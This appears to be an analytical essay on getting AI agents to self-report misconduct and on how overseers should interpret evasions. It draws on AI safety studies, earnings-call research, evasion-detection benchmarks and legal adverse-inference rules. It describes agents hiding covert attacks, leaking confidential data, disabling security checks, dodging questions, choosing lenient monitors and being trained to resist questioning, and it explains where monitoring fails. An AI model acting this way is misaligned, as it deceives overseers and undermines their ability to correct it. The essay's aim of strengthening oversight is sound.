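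The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret goal. The trained version almost always admitted it, and falsely confessed to one in at most 1% of cases where it had none. Across four tasks, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details. It still pursued the secret goals as successfully as before. The training also made it less likely to obey its operator's instructions when a user contradicted them, which may have contributed to the confessions.

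Li, Phuong and Tan got the most information by starting with a multiple-choice question about whether the model had a secret goal and then moving to freer questions. When they left out the multiple-choice question and asked more openly, the model denied and refused more often. Questions about whether it had done anything harmful also worked less well, partly because some of the goals, such as booking expensive flights, were not obviously harmful. An open invitation such as "What should I have asked you?" gives a reluctant agent even more room to avoid disclosing what it did.

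The training also seems to teach a model to report what it believes, even if that belief is false. When the researchers trained the model to admit errors on questions where it believed its wrong answers, most of the benefit disappeared. An agent that has convinced itself its actions were authorised, as some of the agents in the office chat did with their excuses, may not see anything to confess.

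Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, did not try to make agents generally honest. They trained them to use a reporting tool at the moment they did something covert, so that the report would become an automatic part of misbehaving. Each model learned from about 400 pairs of example tasks. The researchers then measured how often an agent succeeded in a covert attack without anyone detecting it, across 15 test environments:

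| Model | Undetected successful attacks before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% |

Assuming GPT-4.1's attacks succeeded as often after training as before, the agent reported about nine in ten of its successful attacks. Agents doing ordinary work made almost no false reports. The self-reporting also carried over to a test where nobody told the agent to misbehave. In one run, it sent confidential information to a competitor and reported itself for doing so.

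The habit failed more often when instructions presented the covert work as a routine duty. A separate monitoring model had different weaknesses, and Lee and colleagues got the best protection from using both. A strong monitor set to flag 5% of innocent work missed between 38% and 46% of the attacks that agents reported.

Developers can also train a model to be less willing to confess. *AuditBench* (2026) describes a set of models with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and secret political loyalties. The models confessed less often after further training to resist questioning. A developer is unlikely to do this to a product on purpose, but an attacker might, and ordinary training that rewards agents for appearing successful could also make them less likely to confess.

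An honest model may also confess to something it never did. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), confession rates varied greatly with the hidden behaviour and with which of three questions the researchers asked. A control model with no hidden behaviour gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession in response to one of these questions, and the question largely determined its details. The overseer should check each confession against the log, as with admissions made in reply to leading questions.

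### Questions the agent writes for itself

A dishonest coding agent could write ten verification questions about its own work, such as whether the payment test now passes and whether the code follows the company's style. It could answer all ten truthfully and fully, and the overseer would see a perfect score. Unlike a dishonest prover using the Fiat–Shamir method, the agent would need only one attempt.

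The list of instructions in an OpenAI confession works similarly, because the model writes the standards and then grades itself against them. However, the reward model also scores whether the list is complete. An overseer can likewise check whether the agent's questions are complete by comparing them with the log. If none of the questions covers any of the 40 entries that a simple search picks out, the overseer has found a gap without reading any answers.

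Having the agent write the questions before it starts work may also help, because it does not yet know which ones will be awkward. An agent that switches off a security check halfway through, because the check is blocking its change, may already have committed to a question about security settings. This does not help with an agent that intends from the start to steal customer records, since it will still avoid the subject.

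Self-written questions are most useful for catching honest mistakes. An agent that has overlooked a broken test may find it while checking its own work, and has good reason to report it. The overseer should not treat this self-questioning as evidence that the agent is honest, just as judges in the open consultancies could not rely on how convincing an expert was.

### Choosing a friendly questioner

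Companies' earnings calls show what can happen when people control who questions them. On these calls, executives discuss their results and take questions from financial analysts, and the company decides which analysts get to ask. Executives can decline to answer an awkward question, but calling on someone who won't ask one is less conspicuous.

In *Playing Favorites*, Cohen, Lou and Malloy (2013) examined companies that called disproportionately on analysts with favourable views of them. These companies had higher returns in the short term, then did worse when the bad news came out. According to the later version, *Casting conference calls*, they also had more disappointing earnings and more often had to correct their published accounts. An investor who bet against these companies and on those that did not favour friendly analysts would have earned up to 1.49% a month (almost 18% a year)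 more than expected. Evidence from Britain, Canada, France and Japan was similar.

The companies most likely to favour friendly analysts were those with the most to gain from a delay, including companies that had barely met earnings expectations, companies about to issue shares, and companies whose executives were about to sell their own shares. Researchers cannot rerun a call with different analysts, so the study does not prove that tougher questions would have exposed the problems. But the choice of questioners helped predict what was coming, and investors were slow to use that information, much like the trusting receivers in the experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin.

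AI models may make the same kind of choice. Golchin and Wetter found that most models preferred to report to an AI monitor rather than a human one, and gave efficiency as the reason. The researchers then offered a choice between an AI monitor and a junior, senior or lead human monitor. Models split most of their reports between the AI and the junior human, and sent far fewer to the senior and almost none to the lead. The tool descriptions didn't suggest that any monitor was more efficient, so the models' stated reason is hard to believe. An overseer who lets an agent choose its questioner should pay attention to which questioners it avoids.

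### The limit on what self-report can catch

However many questions an agent chooses, they will expose only agents that are willing to report. Let r be the share of misbehaving agents that are willing, and suppose each question gives a willing agent a chance a of naming a bad action. If the questions are independent, m of them catch a share of misbehaving agents equal to

r × [1 − (1 − a)^m].

The part in brackets approaches 1 as the number of questions grows, so the total approaches r and never exceeds it. If 30 of 100 misbehaving coding agents are willing to report, one good question might catch all 30, but a thousand more questions would not catch the other 70. Random draws have no such limit, because an unwilling agent cannot stop the overseer from reading the log.

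The table shows the results when the overseer also draws entries at random, with repeats allowed, from the logs of agents that report nothing. Four of each agent's 200 actions are bad, and willing agents always name at least one of the four.

| Misbehaving agents willing to report | Caught by self-report alone | With 20 random draws | With 149 random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 16% | 44% | 96% |
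| 50% | 50% | 67% | 98% |
| 90% | 90% | 93% | More than 99% |

Agents' willingness to confess also determines how much an overseer can learn from a clean self-report. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents have misbehaved and honest agents never confess falsely. If 90 of the 100 confess, 10 of the remaining 910 agents are guilty, or about 1%. If 16 confess, 84 of the remaining 984 are guilty, or about 8.5%, only slightly below the original 10%.

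Nobody can measure r directly for agents that hide their misconduct. Developers have to estimate it from tests where they know what the agent did, and most of the misbehaviour in those tests came from instructions or traps that researchers wrote. An agent that misbehaves for its own reasons may be less willing to report it. If it confesses mainly to minor faults, as the models did in Golchin and Wetter's study, the limit will be lowest for the most damaging actions.

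## How to treat a question left unanswered

An agent that won't report its own misconduct will probably try to avoid questions about it too. Suppose someone asks the coding agent whether it used another team's password, and it replies that it used the test database password as instructed. If that reply has no consequences for the agent, it hardly matters whether the question came from a random draw, the overseer's suspicions or an adversarial model. The overseer has to notice that the agent didn't answer the question, and then decide how much to hold that against it.

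### Whether people notice

People often miss an evasion when the reply is fluent and close to the topic. Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, showed 333 people a four-minute clip of a mock political debate. The second speaker always gave the same answer about universal health care, but some viewers had heard a question about health care and others a question about illegal drug use. Afterwards, viewers tried to pick the question from four options.

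Rogers and Norton found that 88% of viewers with no particular instructions picked the right question when the answer fitted it, but only 39% did when it did not. Most of those who were wrong thought the question had been about health care. Viewers concentrating on whether they liked the speakers did no better than guessing. When the researchers told viewers to watch for whether the speakers answered, 69% picked the right question despite the mismatched answer. In a later experiment, keeping the text of the question on the screen raised the share who picked correctly from 39% to 88%.

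Viewers were more alert when the speaker strayed further from the question. When he answered a question about the War on Terror by talking about health care, 70% of viewers remembered the question, and viewers rated him lower. But they also marked down a speaker who answered the right question with many "um"s and pauses. He scored 2.78 out of 6, compared with 3.24 for the speaker who smoothly answered the question about drugs with his views on health care.

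An overseer who remembers a question may still miss an evasion. Anyone reading a transcript can look back at the question, but they are less likely to do so when the reply is 40 pages long, so the overseer's software could display the question beside every page. It should show the exact wording, because Rogers and Norton warn that a vague caption such as "the economy" might make evasion easier.

Professional listeners react to open refusals. In *Analysis of earnings calls*, Wöbbeking examined 1.2 million of executives' answers on earnings calls. When executives dodged questions or gave muddled answers, their company's share price fell shortly afterwards.

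Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2019), in *Non-answers during conference calls*, measured how often executives leave questions unanswered by searching about two million replies for phrases such as "we do not disclose these numbers" and "I do not know". Executives failed to answer about 11% of questions. However, the accuracy figures from a test on 500 replies imply that the search missed 15 of 71 non-answers and wrongly flagged 39 proper answers.

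### Software that spots evasion

Language models can now do better than a phrase search. In *SemEval-2026 Task 6*, Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) describe a contest in which 41 teams built systems to classify answers from US presidential interviews as clear replies, clear non-replies or ambivalent, meaning somewhere in between. The organisers scored the systems by macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1. For each category, it combines the share of cases a system finds with the share of its labels that are correct, then averages the results across categories.

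The best system scored 0.89. In the organisers' earlier tests, ChatGPT scored 0.41 without examples. Naming the form of evasion was harder, and the best score was 0.68 with nine categories to choose from. These scores are slightly inflated because two people labelled each answer and a system got credit for matching either label.

Most of the remaining errors involve partial answers. *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Tzouvaras, Skianis and Voulodimos, 2026) describes the system that came third. The system made 53 errors on 308 practice answers, but it never confused a clear reply with a clear non-reply. It was wrong 11% of the time when all the human annotators had agreed on the label, and 33% of the time when only a majority had.

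The same difficulty appears in Romanian. A journalist asked a Romanian president whether forests were a matter of national security, and he replied that they were a matter of "national spirit". Ștefan and Nisioi (2026) classify this reply as a deflection in *PolERo*, which covers 3,574 such exchanges. Their annotators agreed only modestly on which answers were deflections but almost always on which were claims of ignorance. The best models scored about 0.76 for clarity and 0.68 for the form of evasion.

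For an honest agent, the main danger is that software will misclassify its caution as evasion. In *EvasionBench*, Ma, Lin and Yang (2026) trained a small model to classify executives' answers as direct, partly evasive or fully evasive, and it scored 0.849. About half of its 152 errors were direct answers that it labelled partly evasive, typically because the speaker had hedged. For example, one executive, asked whether something was still expected to happen, said, "We do expect it to occur soon." The model sometimes made the opposite error when an analyst wanted a number and the executive listed specific actions instead.

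The choice of model also affects how strict the check is. Of 3,645 answers on which two models had disagreed, Claude Opus 4.5 labelled 53% "direct", while GPT-5.2 labelled 57% "partly evasive". An overseer who changes models could see the apparent rate of evasion jump even though the agents have not changed.

None of these systems can find an omission that leaves no trace in the text, such as the fourth login that the coding agent left out. *Lie to me* (2026) describes an attempt to detect subtler evasions from executives' voices, but that method can't be used on written answers, so the overseer has to compare the agent's reply with the log.

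### How much one missing answer shows

Lawyers call it an adverse inference when a court treats a failure to answer as evidence against the person who failed. The strength of the inference depends on how often honest agents also fail to answer:

odds of hiding something after a non-answer = odds before × (non-answer rate of agents that hide something ÷ non-answer rate of honest agents).

Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents are hiding something, and 30 of them (60%) fail to answer a particular question. If 10% of the 950 honest agents also fail to answer, that adds another 95. Of the 125 agents that did not answer, 30 are hiding something, or 24%. A non-answer therefore raises the probability that an agent is hiding something from 5% to 24%, but an overseer who treated it as proof would wrongly condemn 95 honest agents.

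| Honest agents that fail to answer | Suspicion after one non-answer, starting from 5% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 39% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 60% | 5% |

These rates are invented, but people's rates fall in a similar range. Thomas and colleagues cite research in which politicians replied explicitly to 39–46% of questions in television interviews, while other people did so for 70–89%. The other people therefore left 11–30% of questions without an explicit reply, though many of them presumably had nothing to hide.

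An overseer who relies on software also has to allow for its mistakes. Software with the same error rates as the phrase search by Gow and colleagues would flag about 51% of replies from agents that hide something and 16% of replies from honest ones. One flag would then raise the estimated probability of concealment from 5% to only 14%, instead of 24%.

A proper answer is also evidence. In the example where honest agents fail to answer 10% of the time, suspicion of an agent that does answer falls to 2.3%. This assumes the answer is true, or at least that the overseer has checked it.

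### Why three non-answers are not three times the evidence

If the coding agent fails to answer three questions about the customer database, applying the formula three times would be correct only if, within each group, failing one question made an agent no more likely to fail the next. In that case, suspicion would rise from 5% to 24%, then 65%, then 92%.

A single cause can explain all three failures. Suppose 10% of honest agents have lost every record of their work on the database, and the rest can answer anything. Then 10% of honest agents fail all three questions, but multiplying the three failure rates as if they were independent gives only 0.1%.

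| Questions left unanswered | Every failure independent | Honest failures share one cause | Failures share one cause in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 65% | 16% | 24% |
| 3 | 92% | 10% | 24% |

In the third column, suspicion falls with each further non-answer. An agent that decides separately whether to evade each question will usually answer at least one of the three, whereas an agent with no record can't answer any of them. Three non-answers are therefore more typical of an honest agent in this case. In the last column, the agents that hide something have decided to avoid the whole subject, so asking the second and third questions adds no information.

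Two non-answers can also share a cause when the subject is confidential. Gow and colleagues found that executives were less likely to answer questions about products, especially where competition was strong, so two non-answers on one conference call may both protect the same trade secret. To learn more, the overseer has to ask about something with a different likely cause of failure, such as an action that the same summary covered and that came just before the login.

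The rates can also change once agents learn that leaving a question unanswered counts against them. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, companies in financial distress had a much greater need to reassure lenders. Gow and colleagues found that these companies' rate of non-answers fell significantly. Agents that are hiding something could respond to pressure by lying instead of not answering. If only 5% of them left questions unanswered, compared with 10% of honest agents, a non-answer would be weak evidence of honesty. An overseer should therefore measure the rates for the particular model under the rules it will face.

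### What courts do about it

Courts draw different conclusions from silence, partly because the stakes differ. In American civil lawsuits, each side can demand information from the other before trial. Rule 37 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a court deciding whether to compel an answer to treat an evasive or incomplete answer as a failure to answer. Without this rule, either side could withhold evidence the other needs by answering a slightly different question.

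The penalties increase in steps:

1. The questioner must try in good faith to get the answer without involving the court.
2. If that fails, the court can order an answer, and whoever loses the dispute normally pays the other side's costs.
3. If a party disobeys the order, the court can treat the disputed facts as established, exclude that party's evidence or even decide the whole case against it.

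The committee that revised the rule in 1970 replaced the word "refusal" with "failure" because some courts had read "refusal" as requiring proof of intent. Intent now matters only to the choice of penalty. This approach suits AI agents because their intent is hard to establish.

The committee also considered defective answers to a request to admit a fact. Some courts had automatically treated such answers as admissions, so a party might discover only at trial that it had conceded the point. The revised rules let a court order a better answer first. An overseer can likewise tell the coding agent that its reply about the test database password doesn't cover other passwords, and count the non-answer only if the agent still doesn't address them.

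English criminal law is more cautious. Before 1994, a judge could not invite a jury to draw an adverse inference from a suspect's silence under police questioning. *Silence of the accused* (Clark, 2007) describes a 1977 appeal in which the defendant had made a statement to the police but first mentioned self-defence at trial. The Court of Appeal held that the judge was wrong to suggest that this counted against him.

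Under section 34 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, if defendants rely at trial on a fact that they could reasonably have mentioned during questioning, the court may draw "such inferences from the failure as appear proper". The Crown Prosecution Service's *Adverse Inferences* says the main target was the "ambush defence", a story that the prosecution first hears at trial. Refusing to answer does not allow an inference under this section unless the defendant later relies on the missing fact, and a court cannot convict on an adverse inference alone.

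English courts also ask whether silence was reasonable. In one case, officers mistakenly questioned a man about the wrong date, and the Court of Appeal held that the jury should not have drawn an inference from what he left out. The courts also protect a suspect who did not know the omitted fact at the time. In some cases, they protect a suspect whose lawyer advised silence because the police had disclosed too little for useful advice.

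This last exception is a problem for overseers who withhold evidence, as the trained interviewers in Hartwig's experiment did, because an honest agent then knows less about what the overseer needs to hear. If the coding agent leaves the security check out of a general account of its work, it may have thought the change unimportant. The omission is more suspicious if the overseer asked for every security setting it changed. If the agent still doesn't mention the change, and then, when shown the log entry, claims that a manager approved it, the overseer has good reason to doubt the explanation.

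American criminal law protects silence more strongly. In *Griffin v. California* (1965), the Supreme Court held that neither the prosecutor nor the judge may suggest to a jury that a defendant's decision not to testify is evidence of guilt. Under the US Constitution, nobody can be forced to testify against themselves in a criminal case, and the court reasoned that inferring guilt from silence would punish people for using that right. It also noted that an innocent person may be too nervous to make a good witness. In *Right to silence*, Wells similarly describes the older common-law right as central to a fair trial.

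The constitutional argument is about protecting people from the state, and it does not obviously give a company's software a right to keep secrets from the company. The argument about innocent silence also applies to agents. Unlike criminal courts, overseers can respond to silence by looking at the evidence. A suspicion of 24% easily justifies looking up every login in the log, though it is far too weak to convict anyone.

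### Allowing for who asked

Honest agents fail some questions more often than others, so the meaning of a non-answer depends on who wrote the question. An adversarial model that earns a reward for each non-answer could ask for details that no agent would have kept, such as every alternative it considered before action 57. If half of honest agents cannot answer a question, a non-answer raises suspicion only from 5% to 6%, and an overseer who treats it like any other non-answer will be misled.

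One solution is for the overseer to penalise an adversarial model for asking unanswerable questions, much as Rule 37 normally makes a questioner who goes to court and loses pay the other side's costs. The overseer could identify these questions by trying them on honest agents with similar records. A questioner with a good reason for asking should not be penalised, and Rule 37 makes an exception for demands that were "substantially justified".

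Overseers can write unclear questions, even though they have no reason to set traps. In a later version of their paper, Gow and colleagues found that executives were more likely to leave a question unanswered if it was complex, uncertain, negative in tone or a request for more detail. A negative question may have touched on bad news that the executive wanted to avoid, while a complex one may just have been confusing.

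Asking again in plainer words helps to separate agents that are hiding something from honest agents that didn't understand the question. Suppose 30% of honest agents fail to answer the first version, but two thirds of those answer the second, so only 10% fail twice. Suppose also that 60% of the agents that are hiding something evade the first version, and nine in ten of those evade the second, so 54% fail twice. The probability that an agent is hiding something then rises from 10% after one failure to 22% after two, because rewording the question removed an innocent explanation for the failure.

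An unanswered question is easier to interpret if it was drawn at random, because the overseer can use the same wording for every log entry and measure how often honest agents fail to answer it. In the reviews by Zhang and colleagues, a missing record leads only to rejection by default, which isn't an accusation. When the agent chooses what to address, it never has to leave a question unanswered, so an omission counts against it only if the overseer is as suspicious of silence as the unravelling argument assumes.

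### When the agent really does not know

The contest organisers grouped claims of ignorance with refusals, and Gow and colleagues also counted "I do not know" as a non-answer. This grouping makes sense for deciding whether a question still needs an answer, but it is a poor guide to whether the agent deserves blame.

When an agent claims not to know something, an overseer can ask why it doesn't know and what record would settle the matter. Civil courts similarly require a party that says it can neither admit nor deny a fact to explain why in detail. If the coding agent replies that a summary replaced its notes on the database after action 90, the overseer can check whether that happened.

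Courts also deal with routine loss of records. In 2012, Rule 37 generally protected parties that had lost electronic information through the routine, good-faith operation of a computer system. Since 2015, the rule has allowed a court to presume that lost information was unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive the other side of it. An automatic summary would be a good excuse under either version, but deleting the database notes just after a question about passwords would not.

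Questions about an agent's reasons are harder, because a model may have no reliable access to its own reasons. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in 2025, demonstrated this by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway in the model estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had apparently learned to explain addition from human writing, separately from learning to add.

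Models have some ability to report on their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), another Anthropic study, Jack Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed an inserted thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Newer models may do better. But some agents in the 2026 office chat came to believe their own excuses, and the models Golchin and Wetter tested that year gave a doubtful reason for preferring AI monitors to human ones.

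If an agent doesn't answer "Why did you switch off the security check?", the overseer should read little into that. A confident reply is not much better evidence. The overseer would do better to ask which instruction, message or error the agent had seen before it made the change, because an honest agent can answer from its record and the overseer can check the answer there.

### Penalties that teach agents to invent answers

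An agent that loses something by saying "I don't know" has a reason to make something up. Suppose a non-answer costs the agent s, a false answer costs it L if the overseer finds out, and the overseer checks a share q of answers. Inventing an answer is cheaper on average whenever

q × L < s.

If the overseer checks one answer in ten, the penalty for a false answer has to be more than ten times the penalty for not answering. If the agent's guesses are right half the time, the penalty for a wrong guess has to be more than 20 times the penalty for not answering, because only half of the guesses can be penalized.

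Ordinary training may already push models to guess rather than leave a question unanswered. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, argues that most tests give a model no more credit for admitting it is unsure than for a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses gets a higher score than one that admits uncertainty. An interrogation that penalises every non-answer would also encourage guessing, with the added problem that the agent would be inventing answers about its own conduct.

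A very high L would make honest agents reluctant to answer anything they weren't sure of, because some of them will give false answers by mistake, for instance when a summary is inaccurate. Checking more answers is safer. If the overseer checks half of them, the penalty for a false answer has to be only a little more than twice the penalty for a non-answer.

The overseer can also lower s for agents that explain why they don't know the answer and turn out to be right about the missing record. Dishonest agents could use this as an excuse if the overseer took their word for it. The excuse is much less useful if the overseer always checks the part of the log that the agent says it cannot remember.
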